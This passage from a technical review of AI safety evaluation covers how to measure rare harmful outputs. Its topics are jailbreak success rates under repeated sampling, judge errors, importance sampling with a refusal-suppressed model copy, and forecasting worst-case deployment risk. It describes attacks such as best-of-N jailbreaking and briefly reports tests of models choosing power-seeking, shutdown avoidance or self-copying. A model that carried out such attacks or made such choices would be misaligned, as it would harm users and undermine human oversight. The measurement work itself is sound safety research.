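This is the same formula as for a request with harm probability $f$, so the growth curve alone cannot show whether a success is a rare harmful answer or a rare mistake by the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) gives the example of a judge with a 1% false-positive rate, which would count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts.

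False flags can also create an exponential phase. They give every request an apparent harm probability of at least $f$, however safe the model is, so the curve has to turn exponential by around $1/f$ attempts. This may be why the phase begins at such different points under Biroli's two judges, which flagged 4.4% and 0.3% of the same answers.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the results depend on how answers are judged. They sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2-7B and drew 100 answers to each at temperature 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. They then judged the answers in several ways.

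| How success was judged | Requests with at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|
| The answer contains no standard refusal phrase | 100% |
| A trained classifier rates it harmful | 80% |
| A larger model, following StrongREJECT's scoring instructions, rates it specific and convincing | 50% |
| Informal check by hand | about 42% |

Some of the answers that passed the wording test were incoherent text containing words from the request. The test was just as misleading for deliberate attacks. One attack had an average success rate of 96.0% under the wording test and 2.7% under the stricter judge, and 31 of its 50 selected answers from one model only restated the request. In a comparison that included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Halder and colleagues also found that checking for refusal phrases overstates success.

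The stricter judge found no successes when Llama 2-7B answered each of the 50 requests once. A false-positive rate of 0.7% would be enough to raise that 0% to 50% after 100 samples per request, so the manual check is important evidence that most of the increase was real. But the manual check was informal, with no written criteria, and the model is from 2023.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked StrongREJECT's own judge, the one used for the 10,000-sample table, on a larger scale. The study ran five attack methods on four open models and had people label 6,642 answers that the judge had scored above 0.5. They labelled only 1,437 (22%) as harmful, even though the rules counted partial compliance as harmful even if the information was wrong.

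The paper corrects each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. In its leading example, this correction moves best-of-N jailbreaking from the most successful attack to the least. Best-of-N samples so many answers that it includes some the judge wrongly flags, along with any real successes.

The paper also tested four other judges on a balanced selection of the flagged answers and found them barely better than chance. The data don't show that they would do this badly in ordinary use, because the test included only answers that one judge had already flagged, rightly or wrongly, and left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Still, adding a second judge may not help much, since the four judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong answer.

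Even a very low judge error rate would matter for the 10,000-sample table. If the judge made mistakes equally often on every request, a false-positive rate of 13 in 100,000 would produce the whole 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 2 in 100,000 would produce the 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Showing at 95% confidence that the true rate is below 13 in 100,000 would require checking more than 20,000 harmless answers by hand and finding no false flags.

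The 22% precision figure may be too low for this table, because unaltered requests tend to produce clear refusals, which are easier to judge than the distorted answers that attacks can provoke. The levels in the right-hand column are still uncertain, and so is the reversal between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, since one model's style may draw more false flags than the other's.

The results of Hughes and colleagues are more reliable, because they reviewed every flagged answer by hand. They counted incomplete answers as successes if they contained relevant information. The review may even have made the final success rates too low, because a run could stop at an answer that was flagged by mistake. The request then counted as a failure, although further attempts might have succeeded.

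When there are too many answers for people to read, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at one. If the judge's precision is 22%, a single flagged answer is probably a mistake, but at least one of five is truly harmful with probability $1 - 0.78^5$, or 71%, and at least one of ten with probability 92%. These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent, but a judge that misunderstands a request will misjudge many of the answers to it in the same way, and accuracy varied widely between requests in the study.

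Judges also miss harmful answers. In Biroli's audit, people found harm in 3% of the answers that both judges had passed, with a confidence interval from 1% to 9%. They agreed with 14% of the main judge's flags and 79% of the stricter judge's. Since the judges passed the great majority of answers, they may have missed more harmful answers than they caught.

When a judge's errors are independent across attempts, misses distort ASR@N less than false flags do. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its panel of judges missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With that miss rate, an evaluator needs about 20% more attempts to reach the same measured success rate, whereas the false flags would give a perfectly safe model an apparent attack success rate of 99% after ten attempts. MLCommons accepted many false flags to miss fewer hazards, and it compares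 systems against a common reference, which cancels part of the error. A judge for repeated sampling needs to keep false flags low, even if it misses more hazards as a result.

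## Measuring the probability of a rare harmful output for one prompt

ASR@N describes a whole set of requests. An operator with a target such as one harmful answer in a billion needs to estimate the probability that a particular prompt produces a harmful answer, with bounds on the error in that estimate.

### Counting harmful answers

Plain sampling draws $n$ answers to one prompt and takes the share that a judge labels harmful as the estimate of the harm probability $p$. If all $n$ answers are harmless the estimate is zero, although the true value is not. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which the chance of $n$ harmless answers in a row falls to 5%:

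$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three thousand harmless answers put $p$ below 1 in 1,000, and a limit of one in a billion requires three billion harmless answers to a single prompt. At 300 tokens per answer, the judge has to read about 900 billion tokens. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000, people will have 30,000 flags to check.

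A model whose harm probability is exactly at the target of one in a billion would fail this test 95% of the time. It would need a probability about 60 times lower to have a 95% chance of passing. To be 95% confident in a worst-case output guarantee that covers 1,000 prompts at once, an evaluator needs about 10 billion harmless answers to each prompt, or 10 trillion in total.

When some answers are harmful, the Clopper-Pearson interval gives limits on both sides. Suppose $k$ of $n$ answers are harmful. The lower limit $p_L$ and the upper limit $p_U$ solve

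$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j} = 0.025.$$

If $p$ were below $p_L$, the chance of seeing $k$ or more harmful outputs would be less than 2.5%. If $p$ were above $p_U$, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer would also be less than 2.5%. The results for $n$ = 10,000 are as follows.

| Harmful answers | Estimate | 95% interval |
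|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 3.7 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 10 in 10,000 | 4.8 to 18.4 in 10,000 |

The top row has 3.7 instead of 3 because a two-sided interval allows an error of only 2.5% on each side. Its lower limit is zero, which adds no information because every probability is at least zero. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, point out that this usually happens when harm is rare. They also show that the interval jumps each time a harmful answer turns up. The evaluator has to fix $n$ in advance, because stopping at a favourable moment invalidates the stated confidence.

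Estimating the probability precisely takes more samples than bounding it. With $n$ samples and a harmful-answer probability of $p$, the typical relative error of the count is $1/\sqrt{np}$, so an error of 10% requires about 100 harmful answers. Yang and colleagues calculate that this precision takes about $10^{11}$ samples when the probability is $10^{-9}$.

### Sampling from a different model

Importance sampling draws answers from a substitute model in which harm is common, then corrects for the difference. Write $\pi$ for the model under test and $q$ for the substitute, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if the judge labels $y$ harmful and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ changes nothing:

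$$p = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,h(y) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,h(y).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the substitute's outputs, so $N$ samples from the substitute give an estimate of it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(y_i)\,h(y_i), \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}.$$

To find the weight $w(y)$, one runs both models over the finished text and multiplies up their token probabilities.

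Suppose an evaluator draws 500 answers from the substitute and the judge labels 100 of them harmful. The harmful answers have an average weight of 0.0005, so the model under test is typically thousands of times less likely than the substitute to write them. The harmless answers contribute nothing, so the estimate is $100 \times 0.0005 / 500$, or 0.0001. At that rate, 500 answers drawn from the model itself would contain 0.05 harmful answers on average, and the evaluator would almost certainly see none.

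The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as the substitute can produce every harmful answer that the model under test can. How much a single estimate varies depends on $r$, the share of the substitute's answers that are harmful, and on how unequal their weights are. If $v$ is the variance of those weights divided by the square of their mean, a formula from Yang and colleagues gives

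$$\text{relative standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - r + v}{N r}}.$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.2. With equal weights, $v$ is zero and the error is about 9%. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million samples to reach that precision, 2,500 times as many as this method uses. If $v$ were 99, the error would be as large as the estimate itself, and plain sampling would need only 20 times as many samples to match it.

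Long answers make the weights unequal because each weight is a product of ratios, one per token. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Then $v$ is about 1.7 for answers of 100 tokens, 54 for 400 tokens and 22,000 for 1,000 tokens. This growth is a serious obstacle for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

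An ideal substitute would produce only harmful answers, in the same relative proportions as the model under test. Every weight would then equal $p$, so one sample would give the exact value. Nobody can build this substitute without already knowing $p$, so in practice it has to be approximated.

### A less safe copy of the model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses a copy of the tested model with its tendency to refuse partly suppressed. The copy gives few harmful answers if the suppression is too weak, but if it is too strong, the copy gives answers that the original would hardly ever write, and the importance weights become very unequal. The method therefore uses a tenth of the requests to search automatically through a family of such copies for the one expected to come closest to the ideal. Some copies switch to the original model partway through an answer,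 and tokens after the switch don't change the weight.

The researchers tested this method on the five models and 313 requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. Estimates from 1,000 samples of the less safe copy generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Overall, they report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, with 500 being enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattering agreement and invented facts, two faults that innocent but leading questions can bring out, and the reduction in samples was larger when the fault was rarer.

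The check does not extend far into the tail, because the comparison of individual estimates left out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 plain samples. This excluded about four fifths of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. Estimates much below 1 in 10,000 therefore have no support beyond the method itself. For one request, the paper gives $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. Nobody can check the Phi-4 figure, and the Qwen2.5-7B figure cannot be right for a model that samples from a softmax.

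Errors by the judge can also matter more than in a plain count. Harmful answers have small weights, while an ordinary refusal may have a weight of 1 or more, because the original refuses at least as often as the copy. In the worked example, if the judge wrongly flagged one refusal with a weight of 1, the estimate would rise by 1/500, or 0.002, which is 20 times the true value.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) independently tested the estimator on Llama-3.1-8B, alongside their own method. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,024 samples.

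| Type of request | 10,000 plain samples | Less safe copy | Weighted Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

At these rates, plain sampling with the same budget would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%, so neither method clearly beat it. The comparison also puts the less safe copy at a disadvantage, because it gave harmful answers in only 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of samples. That made it barely less safe than the original, which suggests that the search for a good copy had failed in this setting. An evaluator can at least detect this kind of failure, because few harmful answers appear in the copy's samples.

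### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events with a method called Iterative Unalignment. It trains the substitute by adjusting the model's own parameters over several hundred rounds. Each round samples from the current substitute, makes the event somewhat more likely, and penalises departures from the original model's token probabilities. The penalty tightens when the weights become too unequal and relaxes when they are nearly equal. Training needs no examples of the event, which would be hard to collect if it happens once in a billion draws, but it does need a signal that tends to rise as the event gets closer.

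The experiments used artificial events whose true probabilities could be measured, mostly the appearance of one particular word in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. The model assigns that word a probability at every step, whether or not the word is sampled. Adding up these probabilities until the word first appears, then averaging the sums over ordinary outputs, gives a reference value that is accurate to about 1% even when the probability is $10^{-9}$. The models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion.

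The results below for GPT-2 Small show how many samples are needed to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, and how much computing time is saved when training is included.

| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Samples after training | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word in 50 tokens | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 92 million | 1,100 | 949 times |
| Three words in order, in 10 tokens | $5.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 521,000 | 512 | 7.6 times |
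| Three words in any order, in 10 tokens | $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common words in order, in 10 tokens | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |

For single words with probabilities below $10^{-7}$, the average efficiency gain was more than 800-fold. A trained substitute needed only 128 samples to come within a factor of about 15 of the true probability in 95% of runs. For the common event in the last row, training is about 60 times less efficient than sampling directly.

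The savings are smaller for the three-word events partly because these events are more common and partly because they are harder. At similar rarity, three words in any order took eight times as many samples as three words in a fixed order, since the substitute has to cover every ordering. Harmful advice can take far more forms than three words have orderings. The guiding signal for a word is the model's own probability of writing it, and harmful advice has no comparably direct signal. The gains were also generally smaller on Gemma-2, so the figure of 800 is weak evidence of the savings possible on a large assistant.

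### Extrapolating from blended models

In a 2026 forum post, Pernice and Aranguri reported that they could predict rare failures with 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They blend the token scores of the original model and a less safe version of it in varying proportions, then measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, without reweighting the answers. The logarithm of that rate was roughly linear in the blending proportion, at least where the rate was below 50%. They fit a line to the blends that comply often and extend it to the original model. For example, if three equally spaced blends comply 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time and the original model is one step further along, the predicted rate is 0.01%.

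The figure of 30 is based on how well a method's estimates separate two groups of requests, not on the error in the estimated rate. Pernice and Aranguri took HarmBench requests that Qwen 3 4B refused 100 times out of 100, and split them by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts. An estimator that was too low by a factor of 100 on every request could still separate the groups perfectly. The method beat importance sampling on this score, but the importance sampler drew from the less safe version at full strength, without the search for a closer copy. The straight line was observed in one small model, and it is not guaranteed to continue beyond the region that can be measured.

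### Harm that the substitute misses

Any method that relies on a substitute can underestimate the probability of harm if the substitute rarely produces one kind of harmful output. Suppose the model under test gives harmful instructions openly with probability 0.0001 and gives the same information inside a story with probability 0.0009. The substitute gives open instructions 20% of the time but tells the story only once in a million samples on average. In 99.95% of runs, 500 samples contain no such story, so the estimate comes out near 0.0001, a tenth of the true value.

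The data show no sign of the error. The judge finds about 100 harmful answers, their weights are similar, and the calculated standard error is small. The estimator is still unbiased, because the remaining 0.05% of runs offset the low estimates on average. In those runs, a story appears with a weight of 900 and raises the estimate to about 1.8, which is impossible for a probability. But an evaluator who runs the test once will almost certainly get a low estimate.

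Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a sample "cannot certify coverage" of harmful answers that the sample lacks. They found that a weak penalty lets training concentrate on a few easily reached versions of the event, which makes the estimates far too low. The usual measure of accuracy, relative squared error, can also hide this problem, because it is at most 1 for an underestimate, even an estimate of zero, but 81 for an estimate ten times too high. For one word with a probability near $10^{-10}$, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet that word showed the largest improvement over plain sampling by this measure. Yang and colleagues therefore score errors on a logarithmic scale and count an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

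*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reached a similar view while studying a different problem, estimating the probability that a random input makes a small model output a given token. Methods that search for such inputs often find none for the rarest tokens and return an estimate of zero. When the scoring rule penalises underestimates heavily, a method that tends to overestimate can beat a less biased one. Safety auditors have reason to prefer such a rule, since underestimating the rate creates a false sense of security, while overestimating it mainly wastes effort.

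Liu and colleagues deliberately produced the failure by estimating how often a 33-million-parameter story model writes text with a toxicity score above 5, then lowering the threshold and reusing the same samples. The table gives probabilities per 100,000 outputs.

| Toxicity threshold | Plain sampling | Less safe copy | Weighted Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 4.5 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
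| 4 | 12.2 | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 12.1 | 28.5 |

The less safe copy gave an accurate estimate for the harm it had been tuned to produce. At the lowest threshold, its estimate was 58% too low because it seldom wrote the milder texts that also counted as harmful there.

Weighted Ensemble avoids the problem by taking every token from the original model. It generates many answers in parallel and pauses at set points to group the unfinished ones by the model's internal activations or the judge's score so far. It then copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. If four answers with a weight of 0.001 each become 40, each new one has a weight of 0.0001. The estimate is the sum of the harmful answers' final weights. Liu and colleagues prove that it is unbiased for any choice of groups.

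The gain is small, however. On another story prompt, where the event had a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version needed roughly half as many samples as plain sampling would. A single run may still give too low an estimate, because poor grouping can leave a promising beginning with too few continuations.

### Lower limits from the output tree

Nazeri and colleagues compute a guaranteed lower bound on the harm probability $p$ instead of estimating it. They treat all possible answers as a tree, in which each branch adds a token and has the probability that the model gives that token. They search part of the tree for harmful texts and add up the probabilities of those they find. This sum is a lower bound because the unexplored parts can only add to it.

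The method assumes that harmful text stays harmful whatever follows it, so once the judge flags the beginning of an output, all continuations of that beginning count as harmful. If the three tokens of one beginning have probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.2, that beginning adds their product, 0.001, to the limit. A second, separate beginning with probability 0.0004 raises the limit to 0.0014. Unlike a Clopper-Pearson limit, this limit has no confidence level, because the method involves no sampling.

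The search prioritises beginnings of answers that are probable and whose internal activations resemble those of harmful answers. If these criteria guide the search poorly, the lower bound on the probability of a harmful output is lower than it could be, but still valid. In one experiment, the search found an odd word fragment that was always among the ten most likely tokens, though still improbable, and the model gave a harmful answer whenever it was chosen.

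Each method had a budget of 1,000 tokens per request, enough for plain sampling to draw a few dozen answers at most. These results are for temperature 1 and a decoder that keeps the 20 most likely tokens.

| Model and subject of the request | Harmful share, plain sampling | Clopper-Pearson interval | Lower limit from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosives | 0 | 0 to 28% | $3.1 \times 10^{-14}$ |
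| Llama-3.2-3B, explosives | 0 | 0 to 5.2% | $4.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Wi-Fi hacking | 0 | 0 to 9.2% | $4.3 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Llama-3.2-3B, bank robbery | 0 | 0 to 11.9% | $1.8 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Llama-3.1-8B, explosives | 0 | 0 to 6.8% | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Llama-3.1-8B, bank robbery | 2.5% | 0.06 to 13.1% | $8.2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wi-Fi hacking | 10% | 2.7 to 23.5% | $5.7 \times 10^{-16}$ |

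Five of the seven limits are above one in a billion, so the models fail a target of $10^{-9}$ for those requests. In most cases, a few minutes of plain sampling would not have shown this. But the limits are poor estimates of the actual probability. In the last row, plain sampling found harm in a tenth of its answers, about 14 orders of magnitude above the limit. With a decoder that kept ten tokens, the limit for the bank robbery request to Llama-3.1-8B was $4.2 \times 10^{-9}$, while sampling found harm in 8.6% of answers. When harm is that common, a handful of samples is much more informative than the limit.

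The usefulness of a limit also depends on how well the judge identifies harm. In most of these experiments, the judge was a short list of forbidden words, so a refusal containing one of them would count as harmful. A word list satisfies the assumption that text judged harmful stays harmful as it continues. A more sensible judge might violate it, for example by flagging an opening that looked like compliance and then clearing the full answer. The sum could then exceed the true probability.

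### Why upper limits cost more

The same tree could in principle give an upper limit on $p$, by adding up the probabilities of the harmless answers and subtracting the total from 1. But an answer that begins harmlessly can still turn harmful, so the search would have to follow every branch to its end. To show that $p$ is below one in a billion, it would have to cover all but a billionth of the model's probability. A typical long answer has a tiny probability, so that would take far too many answers to be feasible.

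Importance sampling has the same asymmetry. An unbiased estimate that is never negative can exceed 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time, since otherwise its average would be too high. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a rigorous 95% lower limit, provided the judge is right and the evaluator chose the substitute before drawing the samples. In the worked example, the estimate of 0.0001 gives a lower limit of 0.000005 on the harm probability. Multiplying the estimate by a fixed number does not give a similar upper limit, because an estimate can be far too low nearly every time and still be right on average.

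No substitute can remove this difficulty for every kind of harm. For any substitute $q$, we can rank all texts by the ratio $q(y)/\pi(y)$ and collect them from the lowest ratio up until their total probability under the model being tested reaches $p$. The ratio averages 1 over the model's outputs, so it averages at most 1 over the collected texts, and their total probability under the substitute is at most $p$. If those texts are the harmful ones, sampling from the substitute finds them no faster than plain sampling, and ruling them out with 95% confidence again takes about $3/p$ samples.

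If an evaluator draws a tenth of the samples from the original model, no weight can exceed 10, which prevents the absurd estimates. But finding harm that the substitute misses still takes as many samples from the original as it would without the substitute. In the example with the hidden stories, only 50 of the 500 samples would come from the original, with about a 4% chance of including a story.

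A rigorous lower limit on the probability of harmful output, p, is now practical to compute for a model whose token probabilities are available. Nazeri and colleagues ran each of their experiments in about an hour on one graphics processor. A rigorous upper limit still takes on the order of 1/p samples, unless the evaluator can justify an assumption about which texts are harmful and how often the substitute writes them.

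## Forecasting failures in deployment from a small test

Even a safety test of 1,000 prompts sampled at random from real use has only about a one-in-a-million chance of including the riskiest of a billion deployment prompts. An operator who has measured the harm probability of every test prompt still has to estimate how much riskier the worst deployment prompts will be.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic proposed extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in the test. Unlike ASR@N, which covers a fixed set of requests, this forecast covers new prompts and depends on the ones the model handles worst.

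### Worst-query risk and aggregate risk

Let $p_i$ be the harm probability of the $i$-th of $n$ deployment prompts. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the largest $p_i$, the harm probability of the most dangerous prompt that anyone sends.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts whose harm probability exceeds some threshold $\tau$, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each prompt once, $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$.

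Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is low. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the worst-query risk is one in a million, but the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output, is 63%.

All three depend on $Q(n)$, the harm probability that one in $n$ prompts reaches or exceeds. A test of $m$ prompts can directly estimate $Q(n)$ only up to about $n = m$.

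### A line through the ten highest scores

The method converts each harm probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises with $p$. A probability of $10^{-6}$ has a score of −2.63, and a probability of 50% has a score of 0.37. The next step ranks the $m$ test prompts by score. A fraction $i/m$ of them score at least as high as the $i$-th, so each of the ten highest scores gives a point $(\psi_i, \log(i/m))$. A least-squares line through the ten points,

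$$\log(i/m) \approx a\psi_i + b,$$

has a negative slope $a$. Setting the left side to $\log(1/n)$ gives the forecast score for one prompt in $n$:

$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = \exp\!\big(-e^{-\psi(n)}\big).$$

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, and the ten highest scores lie on a line, rising from −2.91 (a harm probability of $10^{-8}$) for the tenth-highest to −2.63 ($10^{-6}$) for the highest. Then $a$ is about −8.0 and $b$ is about −27.9. The forecast score rises by 0.288 for each tenfold increase in $n$, which multiplies $\log(1/Q)$ by 0.75.

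| Prompts, $n$ | Score | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.34 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | −2.05 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | −1.76 | 1 in 340 |
| 1 billion | −0.90 | 8.6% |

A test that drew one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly find no harm. Yet the line implies that a deployment with a billion prompts would include a prompt with a nearly 9% chance of producing a harmful output. Adding up the harm probabilities along the line gives an aggregate risk of about 3% for a million prompts, ten times the risk from the worst single prompt among them. For a billion prompts, the same sum gives about 30 harmful outputs.

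Small errors in the slope cause large errors in a forecast this far beyond the test data. If each tenfold increase multiplied $\log(1/Q)$ by 0.8 instead of 0.75, the forecast for a billion prompts would be 2.7%, and at 0.7 it would be 20%. Only ten points determine the slope, so another random sample of test prompts could easily change it this much.

### Why extreme value theory suggests a straight line

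Extreme value theory studies the largest of many random draws. Its central theorem covers any distribution whose maximum settles into a stable shape, after suitable rescaling, as the number of draws grows. Only three families of shapes are possible, and one of them is the Gumbel distribution. If the highest of $m$ scores follows it, then

$$P(\text{highest score} \le \psi) = \exp\!\big(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/s}\big)$$

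for some location $\mu$ and scale $s$. Now let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. All $m$ scores are at most $\psi$ with probability $(1-S(\psi))^m$, which is close to $e^{-mS(\psi)}$ when $S(\psi)$ is small. Equating the two expressions and taking logarithms gives

$$\log S(\psi) \approx -\frac{\psi - \mu}{s} - \log m,$$

a straight line in $\psi$.

Jones and colleagues assume that language models belong to the Gumbel family, which the theory does not show. They support the assumption by analogy with training, where a model's average loss falls as a power of the amount of training, because keeping the riskiest of $n$ prompts is also a kind of optimisation. Membership in the family also does not make the line straight over long distances. A normal distribution is a member, but the logarithm of its tail falls roughly like $-\psi^2/2$, so the line keeps bending. A forecast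 over several orders of magnitude needs the stronger assumption that the tail is nearly straight within the test and stays so beyond it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, the researchers chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts for each question. The researchers then split the prompts into small tests and larger simulated deployments and compared the forecasts with the measured values. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

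Of the forecasts of worst-query risk that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% were. The baseline, a log-normal model, fits a bell curve to all the scores, so it relies more on typical prompts than on the riskiest ones. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude.

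| Quantity | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, so some of the misses were very large. The line underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal fit did so in 72%.

These figures measure a proxy for harm. Sampling thousands of answers to every prompt would have taken too much compute, so the experiment mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence containing the answer to the question, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. The forecasts of behaviour frequency used the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it. That probability is relevant to an attacker only if the attacker can write the start of the model's answer. *Estimating Tail Risks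 in Language Model Output Distributions* criticises such hand-made proxies and replaces them with importance-sampling estimates of harm probability.

A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real harm. The researchers drew 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and measured how often an answer contained the key word anywhere. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of three when they used the highest value in the test as the forecast. The largest deployment, however, had only 10,000 prompts.

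Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions for an assistant in some job) and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. An operator needs the forecast most when no test prompt has made the misaligned answer the more likely one. In those cases the average errors were closer, at 0.14 for their method and 0.18 for the log-normal fit.

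In the worst-query experiments, deployments were at most 900 times the size of their tests. Nobody has checked a millionfold extrapolation, such as from a thousand prompts to a billion.

### When people word their requests differently

The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, but changes in wording alone can break that assumption. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used Grok-3 to write 25 rewordings of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests, with no attempt at a jailbreak, and estimated how likely each version was to produce a harmful response. The table shows how three models responded to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

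| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 45% |

The rewording that affected Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B so strongly asked how people could spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently", while the original asked for the best way to spread such attitudes. The table shows the worst of 25 versions, so a typical rewording had a smaller effect. The lowest estimates may also be too low, because importance sampling can miss harmful answers. But plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers after fewer attempts.

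When a model is sensitive to wording, a benchmark with one careful wording per request is a poor basis for forecasting what users will get. A forecast can still be valid if the test prompts vary in the same way as real ones.

In the same paper, the researchers used their estimates to forecast risk on new prompts. If a share $F(\tau)$ of prompts have a harm probability of at most $\tau$, then the chance that at least one of $n$ prompts has a harm probability above $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. The researchers estimated $F$ from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, and their predictions closely matched the results on the other 70%. This was an easy test because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and a random split of individual rewordings puts versions of nearly every request in both.

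Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, prove that a small KL divergence between test and deployment scores does not guarantee an accurate forecast of deployment failures. Their counterexample mixes a much riskier kind of prompt into the deployment, at a rate of two in every $n$. As $n$ grows, the KL divergence approaches zero, but the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds can be arbitrarily higher in deployment than in the test distribution.

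If prompts above any high level of risk are at most $\rho$ times as common in deployment as in the test distribution, an operator can correct for this by forecasting for $\rho n$ prompts instead of $n$. In the worked example, $\rho = 10$ raises the forecast for a million prompts from 0.29% to 1.3%. But an attacker who sends only prompts that cause failures can make $\rho$ very large.

### A bias towards caution, and how it fails

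Schwarzer and Niekum also studied the forecast's error when both sets of prompts do come from the same distribution. They first found that the fitted line is usually too steep, so the forecast score rises too fast with $n$. If the tail is exactly straight, and scores are in units where the score rises by 1 each time $n$ grows by a factor of $e$, the ranks of the first and tenth prompts imply a gap of $\log 10 = 2.30$ between their scores. The average gap in random samples is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/9 = 2.83$, because the highest score tends to stand out. A line through those two points would be 23% too steep on average. With all ten points, the forecast is still too high on average, at least for deployments up to 10,000 times the size of the test.

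Curvature adds a second error. If the true tail thins out faster than the line, the forecast overshoots even more. If it thins out more slowly, the second error partly cancels the upward bias.

The forecast can be dangerously low when the test misses a rare kind of failure. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time, and the other prompts follow the line in the worked example. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such trick. If it contains none, its ten highest scores give no sign of the problem, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 1 in 2,400. But a deployment of that size contains ten such prompts on average, so its worst-query risk is almost certainly at least 50%.

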